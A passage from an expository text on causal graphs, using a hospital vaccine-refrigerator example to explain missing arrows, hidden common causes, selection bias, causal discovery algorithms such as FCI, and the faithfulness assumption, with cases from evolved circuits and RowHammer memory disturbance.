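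Sometimes an arrow is missing because the graph leaves out the variable in the middle of the route. Suppose the main store room has the same shared circuit as the underground one. If P is the supply voltage, the full route is A→P→V, but the declared graph has no P. The engineer may leave P out, but she then has to draw A→V.

Anyone who leaves out a variable should draw an arrow from each of its direct causes to each of its direct effects. This preserves every directed path between the remaining variables, so the path test gives the same answers. If the engineer deletes P and adds nothing, the path from the corridor to the vaccines disappears, and the robot treats a state that can spoil them as harmless. Leaving out a variable that is only a common cause removes no directed path between the others.

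Shared supplies are easy to omit in this way. If ten appliances share the circuit, a graph that includes P needs ten arrows into it, one from each appliance's load, and ten arrows out, one to each appliance's performance. Without P, the graph needs a hundred arrows, most of them between appliances that have nothing else in common. Few people would think to draw an arrow from a kettle to a vaccine refrigerator. Giving the power supply its own variable is safer, and the same goes for shared air, water and floor space.

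### An evolved circuit with missing wires

Adrian Thompson compared the path search with actual interventions on a computer chip. The chip in Thompson (1996), *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, is a grid of small cells, each of which can compute a simple function and pass signals to its four neighbours. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid. A program loaded 50 random configurations onto the chip one at a time, measured how well each distinguished a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, and bred new configurations from the better ones. After 5,000 generations, the best circuit appeared to make no mistakes.

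To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every path through wires and cells to the output. He removed the cells with no such path because they "could not possibly affect the output", and about half the cells remained. This is the same backward search for ancestors as the robot's. He also followed the rule about doubtful arrows by assuming that each input to a cell could affect its result, even where the cell's function should have ignored that input.

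Thompson then intervened on the circuit with a program that picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and kept it fixed if performance did not suffer. Repeating this gave him the largest set of cells he could fix without harming the circuit. Some cells with no path to the output were not in that set. Fixing one of those in the top left corner produced stray pulses or a slight delay. Fixing another, at the bottom right, severely disrupted the circuit, although no neighbouring cell used the value it computed. Thompson suspected that the cells interacted through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

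Some of these effects were hard to detect even by experiment. Fixing a single cell in the top left corner changed performance too little for the program to detect, but performance was clearly worse once the program had fixed all of them. Thompson had to watch an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to decide which cells mattered.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who work with simulated evolution, includes the case and describes Thompson as having assumed that disconnected elements would have no effect. That assumption is reasonable on most chips. Thompson explains that human designers divide a circuit into parts and restrict how the parts interact, because otherwise they could not understand it. These restrictions make the wiring diagram a good causal graph. Thompson's program selected circuits only for performance,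 so a circuit could be selected even if it relied on stray interactions between cells. The engineer's missing arrow from C to V is likewise safer if somebody designed the store room to keep corridor heat out than if there just happens to be a wall between the two rooms.

### Disturbance between rows of computer memory

Hardware that people did design can have hidden routes too. A computer's main memory stores each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. The charge leaks away, so the computer refreshes each row, typically every 64 milliseconds. The operating system gives each program its own region of memory, so a graph based on the system's rules would have no arrow from a program that only reads its own region to any other program's data.

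*RowHammer* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2016), which summarizes a 2014 study, shows that there should be an arrow. To read from a row of memory, the computer opens it electrically and later closes it. Doing this many times between refreshes drains charge from the adjacent rows and changes some of their bits. The researchers found such changes in 110 of the 129 memory modules tested, including every module made in 2012 or 2013, and as few as 139,000 openings were enough to cause them.

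A control experiment showed that repeatedly opening and closing rows, rather than reading from them, changed the bits. One short program read alternately from two rows, which forced the memory to keep opening and closing both. On one Intel processor, this changed about 8,000 bits when the memory was full of zeros and about as many when it was full of ones. Another program read repeatedly from a single address, so the row stayed open, and no bits changed. The missing intermediate variable was the number of times a row opens between refreshes. Ordinary use rarely makes this number high enough to reveal the arrow.

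The earliest faulty module dated from 2010. Denser chips are more prone to the fault, so a graph with no arrow between rows may be wrong for newer modules even if it was adequate for older ones. Likewise, a hospital that buys a new refrigerator has to recheck the arrows missing from its graph.

According to Mutlu (2023), in *Retrospective*, the industry responded by changing both memory chips and their controllers. An engineer could likewise have repaired the graph by drawing an arrow from every row to its neighbours, but it would still have been missing thousands of arrows. Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues (2025), in *ColumnDisturb*, found that rows can also affect each other through the vertical wires, called columns, that their cells share. Repeatedly opening one row, or holding it open, disturbs the voltage on those wires and can change bits in as many as 3,072 rows, many of them far away.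 The researchers demonstrated this on 220 chips from the three major manufacturers. In one module, bits changed after 63.6 milliseconds, just before a refresh would have restored the charge. *ColumnKeeper* (2026), which proposes defences against this effect, describes earlier protections as aimed mainly at disturbance between rows.

### Graphs that are complete by construction

A data-flow graph has an arrow from each value in a program to every value that the program computes from it. A compiler can draw these arrows without experiments because the program's text specifies what each instruction reads. For example, a refrigerator controller might set its motor speed from its own thermometer and a target temperature. If the corridor temperature appears nowhere in the program, the data-flow graph has no arrow from it to the motor speed.

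The graph needs arrows from conditions as well as from copied values. For example, the instruction "if the corridor is above 40°C, set the target to 7°C" makes the target depend on the corridor temperature without copying that temperature into it. If the compiler cannot tell which of several memory locations an instruction will overwrite, it has to draw an arrow to each of them, as with any other doubtful arrow.

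A graph built this way is complete under the rules of the programming language, which say that a stored value changes only when an instruction writes to it. Memory disturbance breaks those rules. Kim and colleagues conclude that an operating system alone cannot isolate one program's memory from another's, and they report that researchers at Google later used the effect to take over an entire computer.

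The graph also omits timing. If a flood of corridor alarms keeps the processor busy, the refrigerator controller may act too late even though every number it computes is correct. The graph leaves out the building too. The air conditioning and the refrigerator may draw on the same circuit even if their control programs share no variables. The vaccine temperature is not a value in either program, so proving that the motor speed does not depend on the corridor temperature is only one step towards a certificate for V.

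### Which missing arrows data can test

The engineer can use the hospital's logs to check the consequences of some omitted arrows. In a graph without loops or hidden common causes, any two variables with no arrow between them are d-separated given some set of the others, and the causal Markov condition then requires them to be independent given that set. The declared graph omits the four arrows that would overturn the certificate, with these consequences.

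| Missing arrow | What the logs should show |
|---|---|
| C→V | Among days with the same outdoor heat, corridor temperature does not help predict vaccine temperature |
| A→V | Among days with the same outdoor heat, air-conditioning load does not help predict vaccine temperature |
| A→W | Among days with the same corridor temperature, air-conditioning load does not help predict outdoor heat |
| C→W | The heater dial does not help predict outdoor heat |

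The check for C→W uses the dial because corridor temperature and outdoor heat are already related through W→C. If the corridor warmed the outdoors, turning up the heater would too, and the dial would help predict the weather.

If one of these checks fails, the graph is wrong, but the certificate may still be right. Suppose corridor temperature helps predict vaccine temperature among days with the same outdoor heat. The explanation could be C→V, a hidden common cause, or V→C, because a refrigerator full of warm vaccines runs harder and gives off more heat into the building. The corridor can affect the vaccines only if C→V is present. A check that succeeds is also inconclusive, because effects can cancel and a short log can miss a small dependence.

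Other missing arrows have no testable consequences. If nobody recorded the outdoor heat, the data would show corridor and vaccine temperatures rising and falling together whether or not C→V existed. A graph with every possible arrow implies no independences, so such data cannot refute it, but it also supports hardly any certificates.

Researchers seldom make even the checks that are available. None of the 234 articles that Tennant and colleagues reviewed reported comparing its graph with its data. The reviewers suggest that some researchers may not know they can do this, while others may worry that revising the graph afterwards would fit it too closely to one set of data. Malinsky, citing this review and 2023 work by Ankan and Textor, says such tests remain rare. Articles often don't give reasons for individual arrows either. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading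 Medical Journals* (Deng and Du, 2026) examined 72 graphs from four of the best-known journals. For 50 of them, the articles did not say what evidence supported the arrows, and only 11 mentioned expert knowledge. Both reviews could count only what the articles reported, so some researchers may have checked their graphs without saying so.

### Testing a whole graph

A large graph implies so many independences that a few will fail by chance, and it is hard to say how many failures are too many. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (2023) tests whether the graph fits the data better than most graphs with the same pattern of arrows but shuffled variable names. The hospital's five names can be arranged in 120 ways. The paper concedes that beating most of the shuffled graphs "may seem like a low bar to clear". It is certainly too low for a certificate, since a graph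 can fit far better than a random one and still lack an arrow through which the state affects the protected variable.

Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026), in *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, use a single unusual event to test a graph. Their test relies on the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. If a variable takes an extreme value while its direct causes in the graph look ordinary, then either something else disturbed it or the graph is wrong.

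A value's extremeness score is −log p, where p is the probability of a value at least that extreme. Suppose a contractor's blower heats the corridor, and the vaccines reach a temperature that they normally exceed on only 1 day in 10,000. The outdoor heat is at a level that half of all days exceed. Using natural logarithms, the vaccines score 9.2 and the weather scores 0.7. According to the declared graph, the weather is the vaccines' only direct cause. In typical cases, if a cause has score s, the probability that its effect scores at least t is no greater than e^−(t − s), which here is 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002. The test examines the four variables other than the corridor, which the blower disturbed directly. Allowing for all four raises the bound to about 0.0008, and the engineer should reject the graph.

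This test can detect omitted arrows that make a certificate wrong, the error that matters most for the certificate. Orchard and colleagues show that the test is sensitive when a variable is really a descendant of the disturbed one but the disturbance reaches none of the direct causes that the declared graph gives it. At least one variable fits that description whenever omitted arrows make a certificate wrong. In that case, the protected variable is among the variables that the state really affects but that the declared graph shows as unaffected. Since the declared graph has no loops, at least one of these variables has none of the others as a declared direct cause. Its declared direct causes are therefore all truly unaffected, and if the disturbance makes it an outlier, the graph cannot explain why.

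The test works only if the disturbance is strong enough to produce outliers in the variables it affects, and if somebody knows which variable it affected first, or at least how many it could have affected directly. The engineer also must not choose a day for testing because the vaccines were unusually warm, since that would bias the result against the graph. An event in which the corridor reached 33°C tests the arrows at 33°C but not at 45°C.

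Orchard and colleagues tried their method on an online application made up of many small services. Its dependency map shows which services call which. Engineers sometimes reverse the arrows and use the result as a causal graph, since a fault in one service slows down the services that call it. In the permutation test, this graph did better than random in every setting, but the outlier tests rejected it more often than chance would explain, and under heavy traffic they rejected it for almost every anomaly. These versions of the outlier tests assume that the true graph has no loops even when we ignore the direction of its arrows, so some of the rejections might occur because that assumption fails. The tests also do not identify which arrow is wrong. On measurements of light from a physical apparatus whose design is well understood, the same tests rejected the graph no more often than chance.

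Instead of waiting for an unusual event, the engineer can replace the vaccines with vials of water, run the blower in the corridor and watch the refrigerator's thermometer. This experiment tests every route from the corridor to the refrigerator at once, including routes through variables that nobody thought to record. Thompson's experience suggests that the engineer should leave the blower running for a long time and also try it with the other appliances on the circuit switched on.

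## Hidden common causes: what they spoil and what they leave intact

Running the blower beside vials of water shows whether the corridor warms the refrigerator, even if nobody has recorded the weather. Logs without the weather are harder to interpret, because outdoor heat (W) warms both the corridor (C) and the vaccines (V). W is then a hidden common cause, and the two temperatures rise and fall together for a reason the logs don't show. Hidden common causes make it hard to estimate the size of an effect, but as long as we know the arrows, they don't make it harder to tell whether a directed path exists.

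### Two-headed arrows

Suppose the engineer knows that something unrecorded affects both C and V. She can leave it out of the graph and join them with a two-headed arrow, C↔V. The graph then consists of Q→C→A and C↔V. A two-headed arrow has no tail, so no directed path can include it. The search from the corridor reaches the air-conditioning load (A) and stops there, as it did when W was in the graph.

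The substitution proof gives the same result. W is now one of the background conditions u and appears in the equations for both C and V. The proof still holds because it does not require different equations to depend on different parts of u.

In *Learning Causal Bayes Networks Using Interventional Path Queries in Polynomial Time*, Bello and Honorio (2017) derive the same conclusion for probabilities from Rule 3. Their proof assumes that every variable is recorded, so we should apply it to the full graph, including W. They add that intervening on a variable also removes its hidden connections. In the hospital's graph, do(C=45) deletes every arrow with a head at C, including C↔V.

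Drawing only C↔V assumes that the corridor does not affect the vaccines, and that assumption can be wrong. Suppose the hidden variable is the temperature of the ceiling space above the corridor and the store room. The ceiling space warms both rooms, but a hot corridor also warms the ceiling space. Heat can then travel from the corridor through the ceiling space to the vaccines, so the engineer must draw C→V as well as C↔V, and the certificate fails. Before she draws C↔V alone, she has to ask whether the corridor can affect the hidden variable, which it cannot if that variable is the weather.

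### Why d-separation no longer implies independence

If the engineer leaves out W and draws nothing in its place, the graph is Q→C→A, with V on its own. The path test still correctly shows that the corridor's state, C, cannot affect V. But no undirected path joins C to V, so they are d-separated without conditioning on anything, and a program that relied on the causal Markov condition would predict that they are independent. C and V were dependent in the earlier table of 1,000 days.

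*Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (Spirtes, Meek and Richardson, 2013) describes a graph of this kind, like the one for Yule's family records, as correct but too incomplete for the Markov condition to hold.

Drawing C↔V solves the problem. The test for separation works as before if we count a variable as a collider whenever two arrowheads on a path meet there, whichever kind of arrow they belong to. Statisticians call this extended test m-separation. C and V are now connected, which matches the logs. The only path between the heater dial (Q) and the vaccines (V) is Q→C↔V, which has a collider at C, so they remain independent until we know the corridor temperature (C).

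### A novel state as a symptom

The certificate for C = 45 shows that the corridor's heat will not warm the vaccines. The vaccines may still be unsafe on a day when the corridor reaches 45°C, because whatever heated the corridor may also warm them.

Whether a correlation is enough depends on the decision. In an example from Spirtes, an insurer can use people's red wine consumption to predict heart attacks even if wine doesn't prevent them. An epidemiologist deciding whether to encourage wine drinking needs to know how wine affects the risk of heart attack.

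Novel states make the two easier to confuse. With the dial at 2, the hospital's equation for C puts the corridor at 45°C only if it is 125°C outdoors. Weather cannot be that hot, so something outside the graph must have heated the corridor, and nobody has listed what else that cause affects.

Suppose that only two things can heat the corridor past 40°C. A contractor's blower does so on 3 days in 10,000. On 1 day in 10,000, a steam pipe leaks inside a wall and heats the corridor on one side and the refrigerator on the other. On blower days, the vaccines are too warm with the usual probability of 0.06. On leak days, the probability is 0.90. A robot that finds the corridor above 40°C and does not know why should put the risk at

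0.75 × 0.06 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.27.

Setting the corridor to that temperature would leave the risk at about 0.06. The certificate is correct even on a leak day, when the vaccines should be moved, because cooling the corridor would not help them.

Premise 1 requires that the state set its variables and change nothing else. If "the state" means a hot corridor together with whatever heated it, the robot must also search from the cause, which it cannot do if it does not know the cause. If an engineer added the leak that heated the corridor to the graph, they would draw an arrow from it to V, and the robot would have to refuse.

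To conclude that the vaccines are no more at risk than usual when a state occurs, the robot needs the state's variable and V to be d-separated given nothing. The graph must show every common cause, either as a variable or as a two-headed arrow, and the Markov condition must hold. The dial passes this test, so an unusual dial setting is no reason to worry about the vaccines. The corridor fails the test, which is too strict for judging the corridor's effect but is the right one for deciding whether to move the vaccines. The path test is enough for deciding whether to turn on a heater.

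### Learning a graph when some causes are hidden

An engineer may know the arrows from the building's plans, but a program has to learn them from the logs. Logs of C and V alone cannot show whether C affects V. Spirtes (2013), in *Detecting Causal Relations in the Presence of Unmeasured Variables*, proves that recording more variables can help, because some patterns among the recorded variables rule out one of them as a cause of another, no matter what hidden variables exist.

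There are infinitely many possible arrangements of hidden variables, so the program cannot list them all. It can instead learn an ancestral graph, which contains only the recorded variables. According to *A Transformational Characterization of Markov Equivalence for Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2012), such a graph can represent both the independences and the causal relations among those variables.

The ends of the lines in an ancestral graph show which variables are ancestors of which. An arrowhead at C on the line between C and V means C is not an ancestor of V. A plain end at C means C is an ancestor of V, unless the data are a selected sample. C↔V therefore means neither is an ancestor of the other. C→V means C affects V, perhaps through other variables, but the two may also have a hidden common cause. An engineer can show both by drawing C→V and C↔V in her own graph, but an ancestral graph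 has at most one line between any two variables.

The best-known algorithm for learning these graphs is FCI (Fast Causal Inference). *A Logical Characterization of Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Claassen and Heskes, 2012) describes its two stages. FCI starts with a line between every pair of variables and removes a line if it finds that the pair is independent given some set of other variables. It then works out the marks at the ends of the remaining lines, leaving a circle wherever a mark differs among the graphs that fit the data.

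To use the result, the robot starts at the state's variable and follows every line except those with an arrowhead at the end it is leaving. If it cannot reach V this way, no graph that fits the data contains a directed path from the state to V, provided the data are not a selected sample.

That conclusion is only as reliable as the arrowheads, and one wrong judgment about independence can lead to several wrong marks. Spirtes reports simulations of PC, a related program, on graphs with few arrows and several thousand records. PC wrongly omitted fewer than 2 percent of arrowheads, but about 20 percent of arrowheads were wrongly added. Wrong additions are more dangerous here because each arrowhead means that one variable is not an ancestor of another.

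FCI can also be slow. Spirtes, Meek and Richardson say it often handles up to 100 variables in simulated data if the true graph has few arrows. *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (2011) calls it infeasible for large graphs and proposes a faster version.

### How data can show that C does not affect V

Claassen and Heskes show that every arrowhead FCI can establish comes from one of two sources. One is a definite causal relation, since an effect cannot be an ancestor of its cause in a graph without loops. The other is the rule that if Q and V are independent but become dependent given C, then C is not an ancestor of either. This rule assumes the causal Markov condition, faithfulness and a true graph without loops, but it does not require anyone to record or identify the hidden variables.

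For example, suppose nobody records W. The heater is on (Q = 1) or off (Q = 0), and the day is hot (W = 1) or not (W = 0). The two are independent, and each value has probability 1/2. The corridor is hot if the heater is on, the day is hot, or both, so C = W or Q. The vaccines are too warm on 10 percent of hot days and 2 percent of other days. On average, 1,000 days divide as follows.

| | Hot corridor | Ordinary corridor | All days |
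|---|---|---|---|
| Heater on | 500, vaccines too warm on 30 | none | 500, too warm on 30 |
| Heater off | 250, too warm on 25 | 250, too warm on 5 | 500, too warm on 30 |

The vaccines are too warm on 55 of the 750 days with a hot corridor (7.3 percent), but on only 2 percent of other days. Someone who looked only at these two variables might conclude that the hot corridor warms the vaccines.

Over all days, the risk to the vaccines is 0.06 whether the heater is on or off. Among days with a hot corridor, the risk is 0.06 with the heater on and 0.10 with it off, because only hot weather can explain a hot corridor when the heater is off, and hot weather also warms the vaccines. The heater state Q and the vaccine state V are therefore independent overall but dependent given the corridor state C, so C is not an ancestor of V.

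If the corridor's own heat caused the difference between 7.3 and 2 percent, the logged risk would depend on the heater. It would be 7.3 percent with the heater on, when the corridor is always hot, and about 4.7 percent with the heater off, when the corridor is hot half the time. Q and V would then be dependent, and the rule would not apply.

To prove the rule, suppose that C is an ancestor of V. Because Q and V are dependent given C, the Markov condition implies that some undirected path between them is open once we condition on C. This path must contain a collider. Otherwise, it would be open even before we condition on C, and by faithfulness Q and V would already be dependent.

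The first collider on the path from Q must be C or an ancestor of C, because knowing C opened it. We supposed that C is an ancestor of V, so arrows lead from this collider through C to V. Following the path from Q to the collider and then these arrows to V gives a route with no collider. (If the route visits a variable twice, we can cut out the detour without creating a collider.) This route is open when we know nothing, so by faithfulness Q and V must be dependent. But they are independent, so C cannot be an ancestor of V.

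This argument does not require the variables along the route to be recorded, so the rule excludes every directed path from C to V, including one through a shared electrical circuit that nobody drew. An engineer's certificate relies on completeness to exclude such a path, whereas the rule relies on faithfulness. *Local Constraint-Based Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2022) notes that without faithfulness, rules of this kind still hold for separations in the graph, but no longer for independences in the data.

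The rule also needs a variable like the dial, which affects the corridor and is independent of the vaccines. If nurses turn up the heater in cold weather, the dial helps to predict the vaccines' temperature, and the rule cannot show that the corridor doesn't affect them. Feedback loops are another difficulty, because the corridor and the air conditioning affect each other in a real building. Claassen and Heskes caution that allowing feedback may change their conclusions.

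### Randomising the state

An engineer who can set the corridor temperature herself can test its effect more directly by tossing a coin every morning and running the blower if it lands heads. The coin now decides whether the corridor is hot, in place of the weather and the dial, so every arrow into C is removed from the graph, including the two-headed one. On average, hot weather is equally common on heads days and tails days, and so is every other hidden condition that the corridor does not affect. Any difference in the vaccines that persists as the days accumulate must therefore come along a directed path from C.

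In the earlier example of 1,000 days, the risk would then be 0.06 in both groups.

Bello and Honorio use such experiments to learn a graph. They set one variable at a time and watch all the others, so a graph with n variables takes n sets of trials. In the hospital, this would work for every variable except the weather. Finding no difference does not prove there is no directed path, because effects along two paths can cancel. Bello and Honorio assume faithfulness to exclude such cases.

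They also consider experiments where attempts to set a variable sometimes fail. If the failures are random, researchers can discard the failed trials, although they will need more trials in total. But suppose the blower is too weak to heat the corridor except on hot days. All the successful trials then happen on hot days, when the vaccines are too warm 10 percent of the time. If the engineer counted only those trials, she would wrongly blame the corridor. She can avoid this by comparing the days when the coin landed heads with the days when it landed tails, whether or not the blower heated the corridor.

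### Selective records

The same problem arises if a hospital keeps only some of its records, for example if the logger saves a day only when the corridor is hot. In the heater example, the saved days are those in the first column of the table. The vaccines are too warm on 6 percent of the saved days with the heater on and 10 percent of those with it off, as if the heater protected them. Over all days, whether the heater is on is independent of whether the vaccines are too warm, but the heater and the weather both affect which days are saved. As Spirtes, Meek and Richardson point out, larger samples do not remove this kind of bias.

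Selection can also hide a real influence, which is worse for a certificate. In the underground store room, the corridor affects the vaccines only through the air-conditioning load. If the logger saves records only when the load is heavy, the vaccines are too warm in 10 percent of them whether the corridor is hot or not. C and V look independent, so FCI removes the line between them. Spirtes, Meek and Richardson prove that when records may be selected, finding no possible path in the learned graph shows only that any directed path passes through a variable that decides which cases enter the data, which here is the load.

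Arrowheads are more reliable than missing lines in this respect. The rule of Claassen and Heskes still holds when the records are selected, although selection can remove the independence that the rule needs. Spirtes, Meek and Richardson give an example with four variables that also works for the hospital. Suppose the logs include the refrigerator's thermostat setting, T, which affects the vaccines, V. The dial is independent of T and V, and T is independent of the dial and the corridor, C. C and V are dependent, and the only other independences are those that follow from these. The learned graph then contains C↔V, which means that neither the corridor nor the vaccines affect the other, even if there are hidden variables and the records are selected.

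This result assumes that the same arrows are correct for recorded and unrecorded cases. Spirtes, Meek and Richardson give the example of a drug that affects survival in women but not in men. A correct graph for men has no arrow from the drug to survival, so it would be wrong for the whole population. Or suppose the hospital's logger runs only at night, when the store room door is closed. If staff leave the door open during the day, warm air from the corridor can reach the refrigerator, and no analysis of the night records could reveal the arrow from corridor temperature to refrigerator temperature.

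## Faithfulness: from no observed dependence to no causal path

An arrow can go undetected even when the logs cover day and night and record the weather, because two effects of the same cause can cancel. Faithfulness is the assumption that such cancellations don't occur. The reason an arrow is missing determines whether the no-influence certificate depends on this assumption.

A program that leaves out the arrow from the corridor to the vaccines because the logs showed no dependence has to assume faithfulness. An engineer who correctly leaves it out after tracing the building does not need that assumption. If she finds two routes whose effects may cancel, she draws both, and the graph fails the path test and gets no certificate, whatever the sizes of the effects. But if she leaves out the arrow because a published study found no difference between hot and ordinary corridors, she has to assume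 faithfulness too, even if she drew the rest of the graph from building plans.

Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, identify which assumption supports each part of a learned graph. Like FCI, the programs they study start with a line between every pair of variables and remove some after testing for independence. If there are no hidden common causes, the causal Markov condition is enough to justify the lines that remain. The certificate depends on the removed lines, and justifying those removals requires faithfulness.

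### Two routes that cancel

Consider a refrigerator in a store room that the weather does not reach but the corridor's heat does. A sensor on the outside of the refrigerator controls its compressor. Let X be the corridor's temperature above its ordinary level, M the compressor's extra effort and Y the vaccines' temperature above its usual level. With invented numbers,

- M = 0.8X
- Y = 0.4X − 0.5M

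Each extra degree in the corridor warms the vaccines by 0.4 degrees through the refrigerator's walls. It also makes the compressor work 0.8 units harder, and each unit cools the vaccines by 0.5 degrees, for a total of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 degrees. The total effect of corridor temperature (X) on vaccine temperature (Y) is therefore zero, although the true graph has the directed paths X→Y and X→M→Y, where M is the compressor's work.

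Real compressors vary from day to day. Suppose this one runs 0.4 units above the level in the equation on half of all days and 0.4 units below it on the other half. The corridor is either at its ordinary temperature or one degree warmer, and the four combinations of compressor level and corridor temperature are equally common.

| Corridor (X) | Compressor's variation | Compressor (M) | Vaccines (Y) |
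|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| 0 | +0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| 1 | +0.4 | 1.2 | −0.2 |

The vaccines are slightly warm on half the days whether or not the corridor is warm, so X and Y are independent. On days when M is 0.4, however, the vaccines are cool if the corridor is ordinary and warm if the corridor is warm, so X and Y are dependent given M.

A program that assumes faithfulness mistakes this pattern for a collider, X→M←Y. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, discusses the same kind of triangle and points out that the false graph fits the data perfectly. In the false graph, no directed path leads from X or M to Y, so the robot would judge both a hot corridor and a dead compressor harmless to the vaccines. The rule that used the heater dial to establish that the corridor does not affect the vaccines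 also fails here, because M meets the rule's conditions but is still a cause of Y.

The engineer might notice the mistake if she checked the sign of the correlation. In these logs, the vaccines are colder when the compressor works harder. An arrow from Y to M would then mean that colder vaccines make the compressor work harder, which is the opposite of what a refrigerator should do. A program that tests only for independence ignores the sign.

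### When the compressor reaches its limit

Suppose the compressor's extra effort cannot exceed 2. Without the daily variation, the equations give these values.

| Corridor (X) | Compressor (M) | Vaccines (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 3 |

Up to 2.5 degrees, the compressor offsets all the heat from the corridor. At 10 degrees, the corridor adds 4 degrees to the vaccines' temperature and the compressor removes only 1, leaving them 3 degrees too warm.

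This arithmetic suggests that an influence hidden by regulation can appear when a novel state exceeds what the regulator can offset, though this general conclusion is not an established result. If the logs contain only days up to 2.5 degrees, they show no dependence between X and Y, and a longer log of similar days would increase the program's confidence that the arrow X→Y is absent, even though it exists. Certificates for novel states are therefore most at risk where a learned graph includes a device designed to hold something steady, such as a vaccine refrigerator.

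The same influence appears if the regulator stops. With the compressor's extra effort held at zero, a corridor 10 degrees warmer than usual warms the vaccines by 4 degrees. A robot with the false graph would conclude that a warm corridor and a stopped regulator together cannot affect the vaccines' temperature, just as it would for each alone.

### The measure-zero argument

Spirtes and colleagues defend faithfulness on the grounds that effects cancel only for very special numbers. Their argument for linear systems goes as follows.

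1. Each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus an independent error. The weights and the sizes of the errors determine every correlation, so we can represent each possible system as a point in a space with one dimension for each of these numbers.
2. An independence that does not follow from the graph requires the numbers to satisfy an additional equation. For the refrigerator, the warming effect, 0.4, has to equal 0.8 × 0.5.
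3. The points that satisfy such an equation form a surface with no volume. Mathematicians say that it has Lebesgue measure zero.
4. Whatever process sets the numbers gives zero probability to every set of points with measure zero.

The probability that a system is unfaithful is therefore zero. Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, compares this to the chance of hitting a particular line on a board with an infinitely thin dart.

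Spirtes and colleagues prove a theorem for linear systems. They expect a similar result for variables with a finite number of values but do not attempt a formal proof. The theorem assumes step 4, which concerns how real systems get their parameter values, and most objections target that step.

Weinberger asks what a probability for a weight could mean, since the weights in a given population do not vary. He answers by adding to the graph the variables that determine the weights. In the hospital, the thickness of the refrigerator's insulation might determine the 0.4 and a control setting might determine the 0.8. If these vary independently across refrigerators, exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but if a technician chooses the control setting to suit the insulation, it is not a coincidence and step 4 may be false.

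Even where step 4 holds, it rules out only exact cancellation. The set of numbers that almost cancel has nonzero volume, and a short log may not contain enough data to distinguish a small effect from none.

### Balance through evolution and policy

Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, replies to the measure-zero argument with an analogy. Rational numbers have measure zero among the real numbers, but we meet them constantly because we do not pick numbers at random. Organisms do not get their causal weights at random either, because those that could not keep their internal conditions steady died, and biologists study the survivors.

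Her main example is the nudibranch, or sea slug. Reef species, which live where salinity varies little, adjust by exchanging salt and water with the sea. In extremely salty or fresh water, this mechanism makes them lose or take in too much salt or water. Species in estuaries, where salinity varies widely, can also seal off the mantle, and their muscle cells have two ion pumps. Andersen says that these mechanisms make internal and external salinity independent over the range the animals naturally encounter. A biologist who knew only the resulting data might conclude that the water's salt does not affect the animal. The reef species show that regulation can fail when conditions go beyond the range it can handle.

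This evidence supports approximate independence better than exact independence. The biologists whom Andersen quotes found that the concentrations of sodium and potassium in the cells both fall at low salinity and rise at high salinity, so external salinity still has some effect on them. Andersen also says that the measure-zero argument assumes all values of a weight are equally probable, but the theorem covers any distribution that satisfies step 4, including one with most of its probability close to the balanced values. Natural selection that only pushes weights towards balance therefore makes near-cancellation common without making exact cancellation probable. Andersen replies that scientists cannot tell near-cancellation from exact cancellation unless they already know the causal structure.

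Weinberger describes the effect of evolution as a selection problem. Running warms the body, but it also causes sweating, which cools it. If animals in which these effects failed to balance did not survive, a study of living animals has a sample selected by survival. Including the animals that died would restore the dependence between running and body temperature. This explains how the cancellation arises, but the robot still has to judge a refrigerator that heat reaches. If the hospital throws out every refrigerator that cannot hold its temperature, it has logs only from those that can.

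People can also create a balance deliberately. In an example from the philosopher Daniel Steel, which Weinberger discusses, a city improves its roads and expects drivers to go faster and have more fatal accidents. It hires just enough police to prevent the increase, because it can't afford more. The improvements then have no overall effect on deaths. Steel argues that wanting the effects to cancel is not enough. The effects are sure to cancel if some process moves the weights towards the desired values and nothing makes the weights drift away at random.

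Weinberger adds that we should include the city's decision in the graph. Road improvements and deaths are then independent only if the effects cancel under every decision the city could have made, including hiring nobody. His argument supports faithfulness for the larger graph. A program can use that graph only if someone has recorded the decision and the data include cities that decided differently. A hospital whose technicians tune every refrigerator the same way has no data on different decisions.

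### Feedback and the Watt governor

A city might instead keep hiring police until deaths return to their earlier level. Many regulators use this kind of feedback, which works without anyone knowing the weights in advance.

Suppose a thermometer inside the refrigerator now controls the compressor. Every minute, the compressor's extra effort M rises by the current value of Y, and Y is still 0.4X − 0.5M. If the corridor suddenly warms by 2 degrees, Y jumps to 0.8 and then halves every minute, approaching zero. M rises to 1.6 and stays there, because the adjustment stops only when the vaccines are back at their usual temperature. If frost reduces the cooling from 0.5 to 0.4 degrees per unit, M settles at 2 instead, and Y still returns to zero.

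The balance now holds for a range of weights. After enough time the remaining effect is too small to measure, so it can be missed even though exact cancellation is rare. The logs are also misleading if someone reads the instruments only after each adjustment. The corridor's temperature and the compressor's workload then rise and fall together perfectly, and the vaccines' temperature is unrelated to either, even though the corridor affects the compressor only by warming the inside of the refrigerator.

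Weinberger's 2023 paper analyses the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. The engine turns a spindle with two weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close a valve, which reduces the flow of steam. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve lets in more steam.

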